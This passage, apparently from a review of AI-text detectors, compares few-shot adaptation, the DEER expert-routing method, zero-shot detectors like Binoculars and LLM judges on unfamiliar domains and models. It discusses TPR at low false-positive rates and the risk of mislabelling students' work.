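The combination still confidently labels many human texts as machine-generated. The original detector gave 60% of the human texts a score of at least 0.95. For those texts $w$ is at least 0.9, so the combined score is at least $0.9 \times 0.95$, or 0.855, even if the adapted detector gives them a score of 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the combination would still flag all of them. It raises the TPR by reordering texts with similar high scores, so users benefit only if they also recalibrate the threshold.

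HC3 is a more independent test, because another team built it and the original detector wasn't trained on any of its texts. The TPR at 1% FPR was 0.896 for the original detector, 0.860 after adaptation and 0.921 for the combination. Adapting with five, 20 or 50 texts per class instead of ten made almost no difference. Shen and colleagues infer that the practice rounds matter more than the particular labelled texts. A run with no target texts would test this, but they don't report one.

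Using target labels more extensively has a much larger effect. On FAID's student essays, the accuracy of Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa rose from 72.7% to 91.5% after further fine-tuning on that test's validation texts. Its accuracy on the original domains was 93.7%, so the extra training recovered about nine-tenths of the loss. When the generators were also new, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 88.2%.

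When developers adapt a detector with a few labelled texts from the target domain, the test measures its accuracy on a barely seen domain rather than an unseen one. That is the right test for a newspaper that can collect its own old articles and generate machine versions of them. But when a teacher pastes an essay into a public website, the developer has no labelled texts from that teacher to adapt the detector with. The newspaper also has to make its machine versions with generators that its contributors use, as in the MAGE test, where the labelled texts and the test texts came from the same pool of generators.

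### Separating shared cues from domain cues

Other researchers change the training method so that the detector can work on new domains without labeled examples from those domains. *DEER* is based on the observation that a detector trained on two domains together misses some texts that a detector trained on only one of them catches. Its design therefore separates what is common to all domains from what is specific to each.

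RoBERTa's output for a text passes through small networks called experts. Each source domain has its own experts, trained only on texts from that domain, and a shared group of experts is trained on texts from all the source domains. A final layer classifies the text using a weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

A text from a new domain has no experts of its own, so a second stage of training trains a router to choose among the source domains' experts. For each training text, the chosen experts' score is the probability they give to the correct label minus the probability they give to the wrong one. The router's reward is this score minus the average score over all the source domains. If the chosen experts give 0.9 to the correct label and 0.1 to the wrong one, their score is 0.8, and if the average is 0.5, the reward is 0.3. For a new text, the router selects several domains' experts and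 combines their outputs.

They trained *DEER* on five of MAGE's domains and tested it on the other five. Its F1 was 2.9 points higher than that of the best rival method on the new domains, and 1.3 points higher on the familiar ones. The averages for simpler versions on the new domains show where the improvement comes from:

| Version | Average F1, new domains |
|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa | 79.9 |
| Shared experts only | 83.5 |
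| Domain experts only | 83.8 |
| Both, with a randomly chosen source domain | 84.2 |
| Full *DEER* | 85.7 |

Either kind of expert alone gives more than half of the gain over plain RoBERTa, so separating the cues may matter less than adding experts of any kind. The trained router adds only 1.5 points over a random choice. The full system's F1 is still only 72.6 on ROCStories, compared with 94.4 on WritingPrompts.

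All ten domains come from MAGE, so the test changes the subject matter but not the generators or the team that built the data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the advantage would hold on a collection like FAID. The gain is comparable to the 3.8-point improvement in accuracy over BERT that Pu and colleagues achieved by suppressing generator cues.

### Zero-shot detectors on new domains and new models

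A zero-shot detector has no training set to overfit, so it should avoid many of the shortcuts that mislead fine-tuned ones. *VietBinoculars* (2025) optimistically describes Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, as able to detect text from any language model at a very low false positive rate, without retraining for each model.

The *DEER* experiments support part of this claim. Binoculars had an average accuracy of 76.8% on the five source domains and 77.3% on the other five. The similar averages are unsurprising, because all ten domains were equally new to it. Its accuracy on individual domains ranged from 60.5% to 86.9%. The researchers computed the statistics with GPT-2, a small, old model, which may have lowered Binoculars' accuracy.

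David's results are much less favourable. He tested Binoculars on texts by four OpenAI models, with scientific articles from arXiv, BBC news and short stories as the human texts. The table shows TPR at 1% FPR, with AUROC in brackets:

| Domain | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 62% (0.99) | 0% (0.88) | 0% (0.93) | 0% (0.80) |
| News | 41% (0.99) | 1% (0.97) | 9% (0.85) | 11% (0.95) |
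| Stories | 99% (0.99) | 40% (0.98) | 27% (0.91) | 30% (0.97) |

On academic texts by GPT-4.1, Binoculars has an AUROC of 0.93 but catches almost nothing at 1% FPR, because a few human texts have the most machine-like scores of all. It does better on stories by Claude models, catching 81% of those by Claude 4 Sonnet, but it catches only 6% of that model's academic texts. David suggests that newer models write more like people, and that GPT-3.5 resembles the older Falcon models that Binoculars uses to calculate its scores.

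RoBERTa caught at least 95% of the machine texts in the same experiment, but David had trained it on the generator he was testing. A fairer comparison uses a RoBERTa trained only on GPT-3.5, which caught 92% of texts by GPT-4o, 57% by GPT-4.1 and 22% by o4-mini. Binoculars did worse on all three models, catching an average of 12% to 14% of each model's texts across the three domains, though RoBERTa had the advantage of familiar domains.

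The choice of metric explains much of the disagreement about zero-shot detectors. Liu and colleagues found that Binoculars had an average AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 on the GPT, Claude and Gemini versions they tested, close to its 0.84 on RAID, which could be read as stable performance. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li instead measured TPR at a fixed FPR on unfamiliar domains and models, and found that Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and several other detectors performed poorly.

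Zero-shot detectors also differ greatly in accuracy. In *Mixture of Detectors* (2025), Fast-DetectGPT was 96.4% accurate and Binoculars 72.2%, but in the *DEER* experiments Binoculars was the better of the two. A developer therefore has to test a zero-shot detector on the kind of text it will be used on, just as with a fine-tuned one.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also simply ask a large language model whether a person or a machine wrote a text. This approach won the PAN 2026 task on reasoning texts, with its shift from mathematics to other subjects. Condrey gives the macro-F1 of four systems on the test:

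| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained classifier with 30 features | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B as judges | 0.72 |
| Calibrated combination | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the classifier breaking ties | 0.85 |

The judges had no labelled examples, so they could not overfit to a mathematical training set. Condrey's optimistic explanation is that language models read a text, whereas the classifier measures surface statistics that change with the subject. The test is more convincing than most because the organisers chose the new subjects and the texts came from outside the training collection. The winning margin was small, since the next best team scored 0.83.

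Condrey doesn't know why the two Claude models did so well. Their agreement may be informative, or Opus may be a better judge than the others. A score for Opus alone would help to show which, but Condrey doesn't report one. The two models agreed on a wrong label mostly for short texts with few clues, which both tended to label as machine-written. This error is serious for a school because it mislabels work that students wrote themselves.

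The sceptics' evidence comes mainly from older judges. Baidya and colleagues prompted several models to judge whether answers to questions were machine-generated. GPT-4o-mini reached an AUROC of at most 0.909 and Llama 2 13B, an open model, at most 0.898, compared with at least 0.994 for fine-tuned detectors. But the fine-tuned detectors were tested on the same kind of data they had trained on, and all of them did worse on the other dataset. Baidya and colleagues also warn that results are hard to interpret when the judge is related to the model that generated the text. Newer judges are better, but in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* even they were less accurate on texts by the newest models.

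Even a macro-F1 of 0.85 is far below what a university needs before accusing a student. Two yes-or-no verdicts also give a user little control over false positives. The user can flag a text only when both models call it machine-written, but if both mislabel the same 5% of human texts, the user can't raise a threshold to bring that rate down to 1%.
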